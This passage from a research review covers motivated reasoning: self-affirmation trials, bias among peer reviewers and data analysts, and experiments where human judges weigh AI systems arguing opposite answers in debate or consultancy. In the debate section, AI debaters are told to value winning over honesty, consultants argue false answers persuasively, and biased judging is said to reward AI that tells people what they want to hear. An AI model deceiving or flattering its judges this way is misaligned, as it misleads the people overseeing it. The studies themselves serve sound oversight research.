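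| Accepting the message | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | Not measured |
| Intending to change | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.23) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.48) |
| Changing behaviour | 0.32 (0.19 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) |

Self-affirmation has a small effect on acceptance, the outcome relevant to defensive processing. A person who had affirmed herself would be more accepting than one who had not about 55% of the time.

The effect on behaviour is surprisingly large by comparison. If self-affirmation works by leading people to accept a message, then intend to change, and then change, its effect should shrink at each step. Sweeney and Moyer also found that studies with larger effects on intentions did not have larger effects on behaviour. Self-affirmation may change behaviour in some other way, or the behaviour figure may be too high. The tests of behaviour in Epton and colleagues' analysis averaged only about 59 participants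 each. Experiments that small can reliably detect only effects more than twice as large as the reported average, so the average would be inflated if unsuccessful ones tended to go unpublished.

Several larger or more realistic experiments have since found no effect. *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention?* (Haire, Lépine and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 563 female sex workers in Senegal. Half of them affirmed themselves by talking for about three minutes about something that had made them proud. In an earlier American experiment, students who had reflected on an important value rated their HIV risk as higher and took more free condoms. In Senegal, self-affirmation had no significant effect on the women's estimates of their risk, on how many condoms they took or on whether they had an HIV test. About 36% of the women who had affirmed themselves took the test that day,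 compared with 39% of the others.

The Senegal study was large and had a preregistered analysis, but the women had little room to improve. Almost 97% said they had used a condom with their last client, and 83% had taken an HIV test in the past year. About two-thirds also feared discrimination because of their work, a practical reason for caution that an exercise in self-worth could not remove.

Taber, McQueen and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting a self-affirmation intervention for use in a mobile application for smokers*, ran an online experiment with 603 American smokers. Some affirmed themselves by completing a version of the Kindness Questionnaire, while the others gave opinions on neutral matters such as whether blue suits most people. All then read a message about the harms of smoking. Self-affirmation did not make the message more acceptable to smokers, and it left them less inclined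 to quit. But participants spent little time on the message, and people who barely read a warning may not feel threatened enough for self-affirmation to help. In *Alcohol pictorial health warning labels*, self-affirmation did not change drinkers' reactions to warnings on beer containers. Travis (2024), in *Effects of a self-affirmation intervention on responses to bowel cancer screening information*, found some evidence that self-affirmation lowered anxiety.

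To explain why results vary so much, Ferrer and Cohen propose in *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) that self-affirmation changes behaviour when people feel threatened, have the means to change, and affirm themselves at the right moment. An experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of planned trials, compares 16 versions of the exercise to find out which details matter.

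Acceptance of a health message is also an imperfect measure of fairness. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* points out that researchers usually choose sound messages, which a fair reader ought to accept. If self-affirmation makes people more even-handed, it should make them less receptive to advice that seems unreasonable. An experiment that used both good and bad advice could show whether self-affirmation improves people's judgement or just makes them more agreeable.

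Thinking further about the threat may also help. In *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, people for whom a message about caffeine was highly relevant processed it less defensively after thinking again about what caffeine might do to them. Like the advice to consider the opposite, this suggests that people are defensive partly because they stop thinking too soon.

### Medicine that is also political

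Political parties take positions on some vaccines and treatments, but not on cholesterol. Someone may resist evidence about a politically contested treatment because it threatens her view of her own health, because it embarrasses her group, or both. Research on vaccines often leaves unclear which reason applies. Participants in Hubeny and colleagues' study leaned toward claims that fitted their attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, but these attitudes can come from a bad reaction to an earlier injection as easily as from party loyalty.

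Nyhan and colleagues showed parents scientific evidence against a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. The Communication Initiative reports that this made parents less likely to call the vaccine unsafe. But it also made them less willing to vaccinate future children, especially if they already disliked vaccines, perhaps because the correction threatened their sense of self. A mother who has put off a vaccination may take evidence that it is safe as an accusation. In a later experiment, however, self-affirmation did not make parents with negative attitudes toward vaccines more willing to vaccinate.

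That result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because self-affirmation often fails elsewhere. Parents may also have accepted the point about autism and then thought of other worries. Even if self-affirmation had worked, the result would not have shown which motive was involved, because researchers have used it to reduce hostility between groups as well as to make health warnings easier to accept.

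Researchers can separate the effects of personal threat and party loyalty by looking at who is biased. A personal threat should bias only the people it threatens, which is why the men in Kunda's experiment were a good comparison group. Party loyalty should also bias people with no medical stake, such as a healthy partisan judging a drug she will never need. It does not always have this effect, since Maguire and colleagues found no partisan gap in how Americans read data about COVID-19.

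The motives can also conflict. A 70-year-old man with a weak heart might belong to a party that plays down a new virus and distrusts the vaccine. Evidence that the virus is dangerous at his age would be unwelcome to him both as a patient and as a party member. Evidence that the vaccine protects people like him would be welcome to him as a patient but not as a party member. Researchers could estimate the two motives separately by asking older and younger members of each party what they expect the evidence to show, then showing them both kinds.

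The distinction affects who should judge a medical dispute between two AI systems. People who do not have the illness have no personal reason to resist a diagnosis, but if the dispute is about COVID-19, as in some debate experiments, they may still want to defend their political party's position.

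## Studies of scientists and peer reviewers

Scientists could also judge a medical dispute, since they know the subject and are trained to assess evidence. They judge each other's work in peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts whether it should publish a manuscript. Psychologists have used peer review to test whether expertise stops people from rating evidence by its conclusion. In most of these experiments, as in the outcome-switching studies of political bias, reviewers receive manuscripts with identical methods but different results. The reviewers usually believe the manuscripts are real.

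### Mahoney's experiment

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran what he believed was the first controlled experiment of this kind. He chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted using rewards to change behaviour. He sent them an invented study of whether preschool children lose interest in puzzles once rewards for solving them stop. Critics of behaviourism said that children do, and behaviourists firmly denied it.

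One group of reviewers read that the rewarded children stayed more interested than the others. A second group saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted in favour of one side or the other. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No results | Ambiguous, welcome discussion | Ambiguous, unwelcome discussion |
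|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews returned | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods 1.8 points higher, or about 0.8 standard deviations, when the result was welcome. A general preference for clear findings cannot explain this, because both versions reported an equally clear difference. But the two groups had only 12 and 14 reviewers, so the margin of error was almost as large as the difference in ratings. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they reviewed for, and had no comparison group of critics of behaviourism.

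The last row of the table concerns an accidental mistake in the manuscript. It described dividing eight children equally into three groups, and Mahoney had not noticed that this was impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who disliked the result spotted the mistake, compared with three of the 12 who liked it. If one more of those 12 had spotted it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

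Other experiments used studies with political conclusions. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe one by Abramowitz and colleagues (1975), who sent psychologists a report comparing students who had occupied a campus building with other students. Left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript higher when it said the activists had greater well-being. In a later experiment by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers judged the same research design more favorably when the conclusion had left-liberal implications.

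### Positive and null results in medicine

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested Mahoney's findings on a larger sample. They sent a report of a fictitious trial to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals and received 210 reviews. The trial tested whether patients benefit from another 24 hours of antibiotics after joint or spine surgery (Science News, *Journal bias*). In one version of the report, one of the treatments did better, and in the other there was no clear difference. The researchers planted the same five errors in both.

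Ninety-seven percent of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other version. Most of the gap came from one journal, where the figures were 98% and 71%. At the other journal they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version (8.2 against 7.5) and found fewer of the errors in that version, 0.41 on average against 0.85.

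This result supports Mahoney's accidental finding, with a sample large enough to take seriously. Reviewers caught few errors in either version, and even those who read the less popular one missed, on average, more than four of the five.

The reviewers had no obvious reason to want more antibiotics or fewer. They may read less carefully when a paper seems successful. In an older study that Science News describes, Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, sent Scandinavian reviewers a paper either in English or in their own language. The reviewers rated the English version as stronger and missed more of the errors planted in it. A favourable first impression apparently made them less careful, even though it had nothing to do with the paper's conclusion.

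A bias of this size would distort the published record only moderately. If researchers submitted equal numbers of positive and null trials, and journals followed the advice of Emerson's reviewers, about 55% of the published trials would be positive. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) studied real submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the same two journals, and found that it accepted positive and other studies at similar rates. They suspect that null results are scarce mainly because researchers don't submit them. Their data cannot rule out bias, however, because if researchers submit only their best null studies, equal acceptance rates would mean that the journal holds those studies to a higher standard.

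A more recent field experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz used a dummy conference abstract. According to Discover, it found a modest preference for significant results, smaller than in most earlier studies.

### Unconventional treatments and telepathy

Resch and colleagues (2000) varied the treatment instead of the result. According to the journalist Geoff Watts, they wrote a short report of a trial of an appetite suppressant, which was either hydroxycitrate (an orthodox drug) or homeopathic sulphur. They sent it to 398 reviewers and got 141 usable replies. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the orthodox drug, but the 95% interval ran from barely above 1 to about 8. The two versions did not differ significantly on eight more specific qualities, including methodology and reliability.

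John Garrow, one of the researchers, was surprised that the gap was so small. He thought that a good trial of an unconventional treatment had a fair chance of publication, and that few such trials appear in orthodox journals because few people carry them out. Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?* that the reviewers may have had good reason for doubt if nobody had offered a scientific rationale for the treatment. The lack of a rationale could justify distrusting the result, but it less clearly justifies calling the study unimportant, because the lowest point on the scale was "trivial even if true".

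Psychologists seem to react to unconventional subjects in much the same way. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology read nearly identical abstracts. The 50 who thought the study was neuroscience rated it higher than the 50 who thought it was parapsychology, which investigates supposed abilities such as telepathy. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) likewise reports confirmation bias within scientific psychology.

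Jonathan Koehler (1993) ran two studies of scientists on both sides of a dispute. In the first, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences learned background information about invented scientific issues, which gave them beliefs of varying strength. They then rated research reports that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) recounts that he took scientists' addresses for the second study from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. In both studies, participants gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs. Because the issues in the first study were invented, nobody had a career or an identity at stake. Its results therefore suggest that ordinary expectations are enough to produce the bias, though wanting a particular conclusion may add to it.

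The bias was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Resch and colleagues found something similar.

### Should prior beliefs affect judgements of quality?

Koehler also asked whether the scientists were wrong to rate a study lower because its result was surprising. He showed that Bayes' rule can justify doing so, for the same reason that readers with opposite views can reasonably trust opposite sources. But he also gave arguments against scientists adopting it as a practice.

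A surprising result can be a good reason to suspect the method, as in research on telepathy. Suppose a sceptical reviewer puts the chance that telepathy exists at 1 in 1,000 and expects one experiment in ten to have a hidden flaw, such as letting the receiver overhear the sender. A flawed experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time, whether or not telepathy exists. A sound one gives a positive result 80% of the time if telepathy exists and 5% of the time if it does not. After a positive result, the reviewer should raise her estimate of the chance that the experiment is flawed from 10% to about 64%. A parapsychologist who is 90% sure that telepathy exists, but who otherwise shares her assumptions, should raise it only to about 11%. Both are reasoning correctly, and the sceptic is right to ask for the raw data and a replication.

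The antibiotic trial is different because surgeons were still debating which treatment was better. Neither result should have surprised them much, so either one was weak evidence about the quality of the methods. A null result might make a reviewer wonder whether the trial had enough patients to detect a difference, but both versions had the same number of patients, and she could have judged whether that was enough without knowing the result.

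Even a sceptical reviewer should judge a study's methods separately from the plausibility of its conclusion. She may conclude that a telepathy experiment probably has a flaw she cannot see, but this does not make the randomisation she can see any worse. If she marks it down anyway, a reader of her review who also finds telepathy implausible may count the same doubt twice, once through her low rating of the methods and again through his own view of the conclusion. Reviewers can avoid this by rating the methods blind and stating their doubts about the conclusion separately.

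### Scientists analysing data

Bias can also enter before anyone reviews a study. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment during recruitment for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Candidates completed a programming task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were about 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

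The candidates wanted a job and had little reason to care what the answer was, so this is good evidence that expectations alone can make people check some results more carefully than others. Researchers who check only surprising results will leave more mistakes in the results they expected.

Researchers also make many analytical choices that are not mistakes. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave dozens of teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Every team began by reproducing an earlier finding of no effect, then analysed the data as it thought best. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some critics think a more precise question would have removed much of this variation, but no one has tested this.

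Borjas and Breznau reanalysed 1,253 estimates from 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration law beforehand. The original paper had concluded that such characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau disagreed, arguing that the original analysis had hidden the effect of the researchers' views by adjusting for how each team built its statistical model. If opponents of immigration tended to choose a measure that gives negative estimates, comparing them only with teams that chose the same measure would conceal how their views affected their results through that choice.

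Without this adjustment, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 points more positive than those of anti-immigration teams (p = 0.008), roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

The finding is much weaker than these figures suggest. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and researchers were not randomly assigned their views. The raw gap between the two kinds of team was 0.033 points, and it grew to 0.085 mainly because Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline.

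Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, criticized this adjustment. They say a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct the error. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was the only one in its disciplinary category. Adjusting for discipline compares teams within a category, so a team alone in its category cannot affect the estimate. Views on immigration had no significant effect in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis that Auspurg and Brüderl tried.

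A commenter on the post raised the more basic problem that it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is false and that their conclusions need no correction. They had tried 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88%, using a lenient 10% threshold for significance. But these versions combined options from their own earlier analyses, so they are far from 883 independent tests. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which they take as a sign of bias. This is weak evidence of bias, because people usually check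 studies they already suspect. If 90% of such studies were fragile, ten in a row would fail about a third of the time.

The reanalysis therefore does not establish that researchers' politics changed their results, and there were too few teams on one side for the criticism to rule out an effect. Either way, the estimates varied widely, so a single competent analysis of a contested question can be a poor guide to what another would find.

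### Review before the results are known

Mahoney suggested that reviewers judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results, so that they cannot favour a particular outcome. In his experiment, reviewers who saw no results rated the methods at 3.4, compared with 4.2 from those who saw a welcome result and 2.4 from those who saw an unwelcome one, though neither difference from 3.4 was statistically reliable. Reviewers who saw no results were about as willing to publish as those who saw the welcome result.

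*Of preferences and priors* reports an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto used blind ratings of this kind as the impartial standard for measuring partisans' bias. Scientists could apply the same standard to themselves by writing down their rating of a study's methods before they read the results.

In the immigration study, four or five other participants acted as reviewers, scoring each team's design from a description that left out the results. Moderate teams averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. The reviewers could not have marked designs down for their actual results, but they may have guessed what results some designs would produce. Borjas and Breznau point out that the reviewers may also have favoured conventional designs, which are not always the best.

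Hiding a study's results from reviewers does not stop their prior beliefs from affecting which questions they think are worth asking. One of Mahoney's reviewers, who saw no results, wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) uses a mathematical model in which scientists value work that changes their beliefs. Reviewers know how far a study has changed their beliefs once they see the results, but have to guess if they see only a plan. A sceptic would probably reject a plan to test telepathy as a waste of money, although a sound positive result would be extraordinary. As the title indicates, review after the results are in gives scientists more reason to take such risks. Journals that review plans first may therefore get fairer judgements of method but fewer surprising discoveries.

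### Experts as the standard of truth

These experiments show that scientists can be biased, but not whether they are less biased than the public, because none gave the same manuscripts to lay people. Scientists can also change their minds. When researchers followed psychologists through several large replication projects, the psychologists updated their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, though less than they should have under a Bayesian model. They did not become more critical of a replication when it threatened a belief they held.

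Consulting several experts can give a more dependable verdict, but the number needed depends on how closely they agree. Mahoney's reviewers expected their ratings of the methods to agree at about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. Their recommendations agreed at 0.30. By the standard formula for averaging independent ratings, the average recommendation of ten such reviewers would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of another ten. For their ratings of the methods, the correlation would be only 0.24.

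Averaging experts' judgments removes only the errors they do not share. Mahoney warned that reviewers could agree perfectly because they shared a prejudice, and a panel of ten behaviourists would not have corrected the bias he found. A panel on a contested subject should therefore include experts from both sides, who rate the methods before they learn the results.

It may also help to know what an expert believed beforehand. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result should carry the same weight when it supports the researcher's theory as when it refutes it. Suppose a neutral researcher finds an effect 80% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it does not, so her finding has a likelihood ratio of 16. A believer who keeps adjusting the analysis might find it 90% of the time if it exists and 30% if it does not, which gives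 a ratio of only 3. An outsider who cannot check the analysis would have good reason to give his finding less weight, though not to ignore it.

Researchers who study how lay people judge claims often need expert opinion to decide which answers are correct. This is reasonable when experts can settle a question by calculation or by checking a record, but riskier for questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. If most of the experts lean one way politically, lay people who share their politics may appear to judge more accurately than they do.

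## Experiments with human judges of opposed AI arguments

Where experts are scarce or share a prejudice, a lay person could instead hear two AI systems argue for opposite answers and decide which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this procedure, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The two systems are equally capable and reply to each other over several rounds before the judge picks a winner. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the system with the true answer will usually win, and training will favour honesty.

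Suppose one system argues that a drug helps hospital patients and cites a trial in which most patients recovered. A lay judge cannot review the medical literature, but the other system can point out that the trial had no comparison group, and then she only has to decide whether that matters. A good debate keeps narrowing the dispute in this way until it depends on a question the judge can answer herself.

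When two AI systems debate a claim, the human judge still has to decide the final point of dispute fairly. Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate depends on how people reason, including their biases, and urged researchers to test it with human debaters before relying on it. For example, a judge who hopes that a drug works might dismiss a sound objection to it, and the honest system would lose. If many judges did this, training would reward AI systems for telling people what they want to hear.

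The persuasion experiments counted any movement toward the evidence, but a debate judge has to pick a winner. A judge whose confidence in a false answer falls from 80% to 60% during the debate has moved toward the truth but still picks the wrong side. For her to switch under Bayes' rule, what she hears must be more than four times as probable if her answer is false as if it is true. Judges who start on opposite sides can therefore update in parallel and still disagree about who won.

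### Consultancy as a comparison

Researchers test whether the second AI system helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison between debate and consultancy. Judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while the debaters could quote from it. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When AI systems argued, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The AI systems argued poorly. About 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. AI consultants were also bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy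 look safer than it was.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested human judges on stories the judges could not see. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 76% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Making the AI systems more persuasive raised judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy.

Consultancy is designed to be hard for the judge. A judge who cannot tell a truthful consultant from a misleading one gains nothing on average, because a persuasive consultant does as much harm when wrong as good when right. But if an adviser were right 80% of the time, a judge who always believed it would also be right 80% of the time. Outperforming consultancy therefore does not show that a method would outperform ordinary AI advice. Such a result matters most when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser.

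Stories suit these experiments because judges start with no opinion about them. For the same reason, the results cannot show how debate works on people who already have a view.

### COVID-19 and climate change

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges based on their views, half mainstream and half sceptical. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

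Each judge read a factual claim, said whether it was true and how confident they were, and then went through three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters. They had to write a comment in each round and judged the claim again at the end. The AI systems, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, could cite both accurate and misleading web pages, which the judges could not open. The researchers told the AI systems that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. They collected 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

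| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score with debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Brier score with consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate improved judges' accuracy by about 7 points, leaving it 10 points higher than with consultancy. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of judges. All 68 judged consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They knew little more about the claims at the start (63.2% accuracy against 61.4%), but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

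The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after a consultancy.

Accuracy also affects the Brier score, but it does not explain the whole difference. A judge who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Before a consultancy, judges scored 0.029 above the benchmark calculated this way for their own accuracy. Afterward they scored 0.095 above it, because hearing only one side made them overconfident. With debate, the excess fell from 0.039 to 0.021, as hearing both sides made their confidence somewhat more realistic.

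Debate seemed to help judges with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and only the first was statistically significant. The lead was larger for mainstream judges mainly because they did so badly with a consultant. The two groups were about equally accurate after debates, so the smaller lead among sceptics doesn't show that they resisted the truth. After debates, the odds of a correct answer were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics, a difference that could easily be chance. After consultancies, they were 0.70 times as high. Given the overall averages, these ratios correspond to final accuracies of roughly 71% for mainstream judges and 69% for sceptics with debate, and 56% and 64% with consultancy.

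Even that difference is uncertain, because the test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was not significant (p = 0.13). The data are compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

The final version of the paper also reports human judges' verdicts on climate claims, which an earlier version had tested only with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably about 4. The benefit therefore extends beyond COVID-19, but it may be quite small on other subjects.

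### Claims about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans had or had not developed supersonic aircraft, and then between two more specific ones. Here, the true specific statement was that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had funded research into such flights and given up because they were not viable. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, participants chose again. Each person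 judged only one claim, so unlike Rahman's judges they could not improve with practice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Readers can also use the published percentages to calculate how many people changed their minds.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
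| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people gave up a right answer, not because it corrected more mistakes. In consultancy, 34 of the 80 judges switched sides. If about half of the judges met a consultant who disagreed with them, and people switched only toward the consultant's answer, then roughly 85% of those who heard a contrary case accepted it. These judges were too trusting rather than stubborn. They usually believed what a fluent AI system told them about a subject they did not know, and they became more confident as they did so.

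The debate judges started 10 points below the consultancy judges, so they had more mistakes to correct, which partly explains their 16-point gain. The final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, are too close for samples of this size to rule out chance. Comparing how often people changed their minds is fairer, because those rates depend much less on where each group started. If the debate judges had started at 51.3%, as the consultancy judges did, and switched at the same rates as before, they would have finished at about 63%, a smaller gain of 12 points but a larger final lead over consultancy.

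A score of 41.3% is also below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the debate judges may have been unlucky with their first guesses, and guessing again would then have improved their score without any debate. But guessing alone would not explain why a third of the judges who were wrong changed their answers, compared with only a tenth of those who were right.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate about one claim helped people judge a related one. A further 89 people answered a question about the debated claim before reading the debate and a question about a different claim on the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the second figure was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, since the second figure was almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate experiment.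 The interval around the difference between those two figures runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the result would also be compatible with no carry-over.

The materials also made it unusually easy to apply a lesson from one debate to other questions. Carro and colleagues told each debater to argue in line with one of the two general statements. If someone learns from a debate about American regulations that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, they can work out the answer to most other questions on the topic. In political and medical disputes, one answer seldom settles so many others. For example, knowing that one vaccine is safe doesn't help much in judging whether a lockdown saved lives.

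### Panels, voting and speaking order

A single verdict is unreliable when judges are right less than 60% of the time, so Carro and colleagues looked at groups. They sorted 216 people who had already taken part into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided by vote.

| | Groups right before | Groups right after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
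| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements are significant and larger than the one in the main debate experiment. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any method in the study, though it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72. The gap was the same before the debate, so the debate helped both methods equally.

Part of the gain from voting is arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

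p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 35%. Voting therefore moves accuracy further from 50%, whether the judges start above or below it. Three judges as good as those in Khan's experiment, each right 88% of the time, should reach 96%, and combining votes in that experiment raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

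Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most of the judges get wrong. In half of Carro's groups, most members had started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Weighted voting raised those groups' accuracy from 19% to 44%, but most of their verdicts were still wrong. Groups in which most members had started with the right belief finished at 86%. A panel drawn from one side of a political dispute might resemble the groups that started with the wrong belief whenever its side is mistaken.

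In these experiments, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. An organisation could therefore act only on confident verdicts and refer the rest to someone else, though that may work less well for political claims. In Gawronski, Ng and Luke's study of news headlines, people who were more confident of their ability to spot false news were more discerning but also more partisan, so weighting verdicts by confidence could give partisans more influence.

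Discussion did not significantly help judges. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. In another experiment, people discussed the claim with two AI systems that took opposite sides, which did not help significantly either. By contrast, Carro and colleagues cite work by Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) in which groups with political biases became more accurate and less polarized when their members influenced one another. Those groups were not judging a debate, and strangers talking briefly about exoplanets may have little to teach each other.

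In earlier work, Carro's team found that when AI systems took turns arguing, judges favoured the one that spoke second. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument at once, while the first has to wait for another round. In the 2026 experiments, both debaters therefore wrote each round's argument at the same time, without seeing the other's, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders. Switching the order between judges cancels the advantage on average, but it does not help a judge who reads only one version, so simultaneous arguments are the better safeguard in a real dispute with a single judge.

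### The case where the truth is unwelcome

Motivated reasoning would do the most damage when the judge's own group rejects the true answer. An experiment to test this would need a claim with a known answer, a group that treats the false answer as a sign of loyalty, and judges who belong to that group. Neither of the two main experiments clearly provides all three.

Rahman and colleagues came closer. They screened their claims partly for whether existing beliefs might affect people's answers. Americans had political reasons to care about one claim, that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. But other claims were that men often produce more antibodies than women, or that flying has helped bats evolve protection against viruses, and people were unlikely to upset their friends by accepting the truth about bats.

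The judges' first answers suggest that much of the material was of the second kind. Sceptics started almost level with mainstream judges, but they should have started well behind if sceptical views had led people to wrong answers on most of the claims. Each group's beliefs may also have misled it on different claims, so that the errors cancelled out in the averages. For example, sceptics might have been too hopeful about an unproven drug, and mainstream judges too ready to believe anything alarming about the virus.

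An average can hide a serious failure in the same way. Suppose the truth was unwelcome to the judge on a quarter of the claims, and judges got only half of those right after a debate. If they got 77% of the others right, their overall accuracy would still be about 70%, as it was in the experiment. To check for this, researchers would have to compare judges' accuracy on claims whose true answer suits them with their accuracy on the rest, as the headline studies do, because sorting the judges into sceptics and others does not separate the two kinds of claim.

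Carro and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid the problem of identity. Politically divisive questions often have no agreed answer, and without one it is impossible to tell whether a judge has improved. The researchers therefore chose subjects on which they expected beliefs to be weak. For example, people who thought that exoplanets were still speculative had probably just not heard that their existence had been confirmed.

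Their data nevertheless allow a small test of whether an existing belief makes a mistake harder to correct. Of the people who chose the false specific statement, 36 also held the false general belief, which fitted their mistake, and 18 held the true general belief, which did not. If people defended their beliefs, the first group should have been harder to correct. Debate corrected 13 people in the first group (36%) and 6 in the second (33%). With so few people, this test could miss a large difference, but the result looks more like people filling a gap in their knowledge than defending a position.

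The experiments support debate more strongly as a remedy for one-sided information than for motivated reasoning. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judge more evenly when something makes the opposite possibility noticeable, and a second debater does that. This should help a judge whose bias comes from not having thought of the other side, but it may not be enough for one who has thought of it and does not want it to be true.

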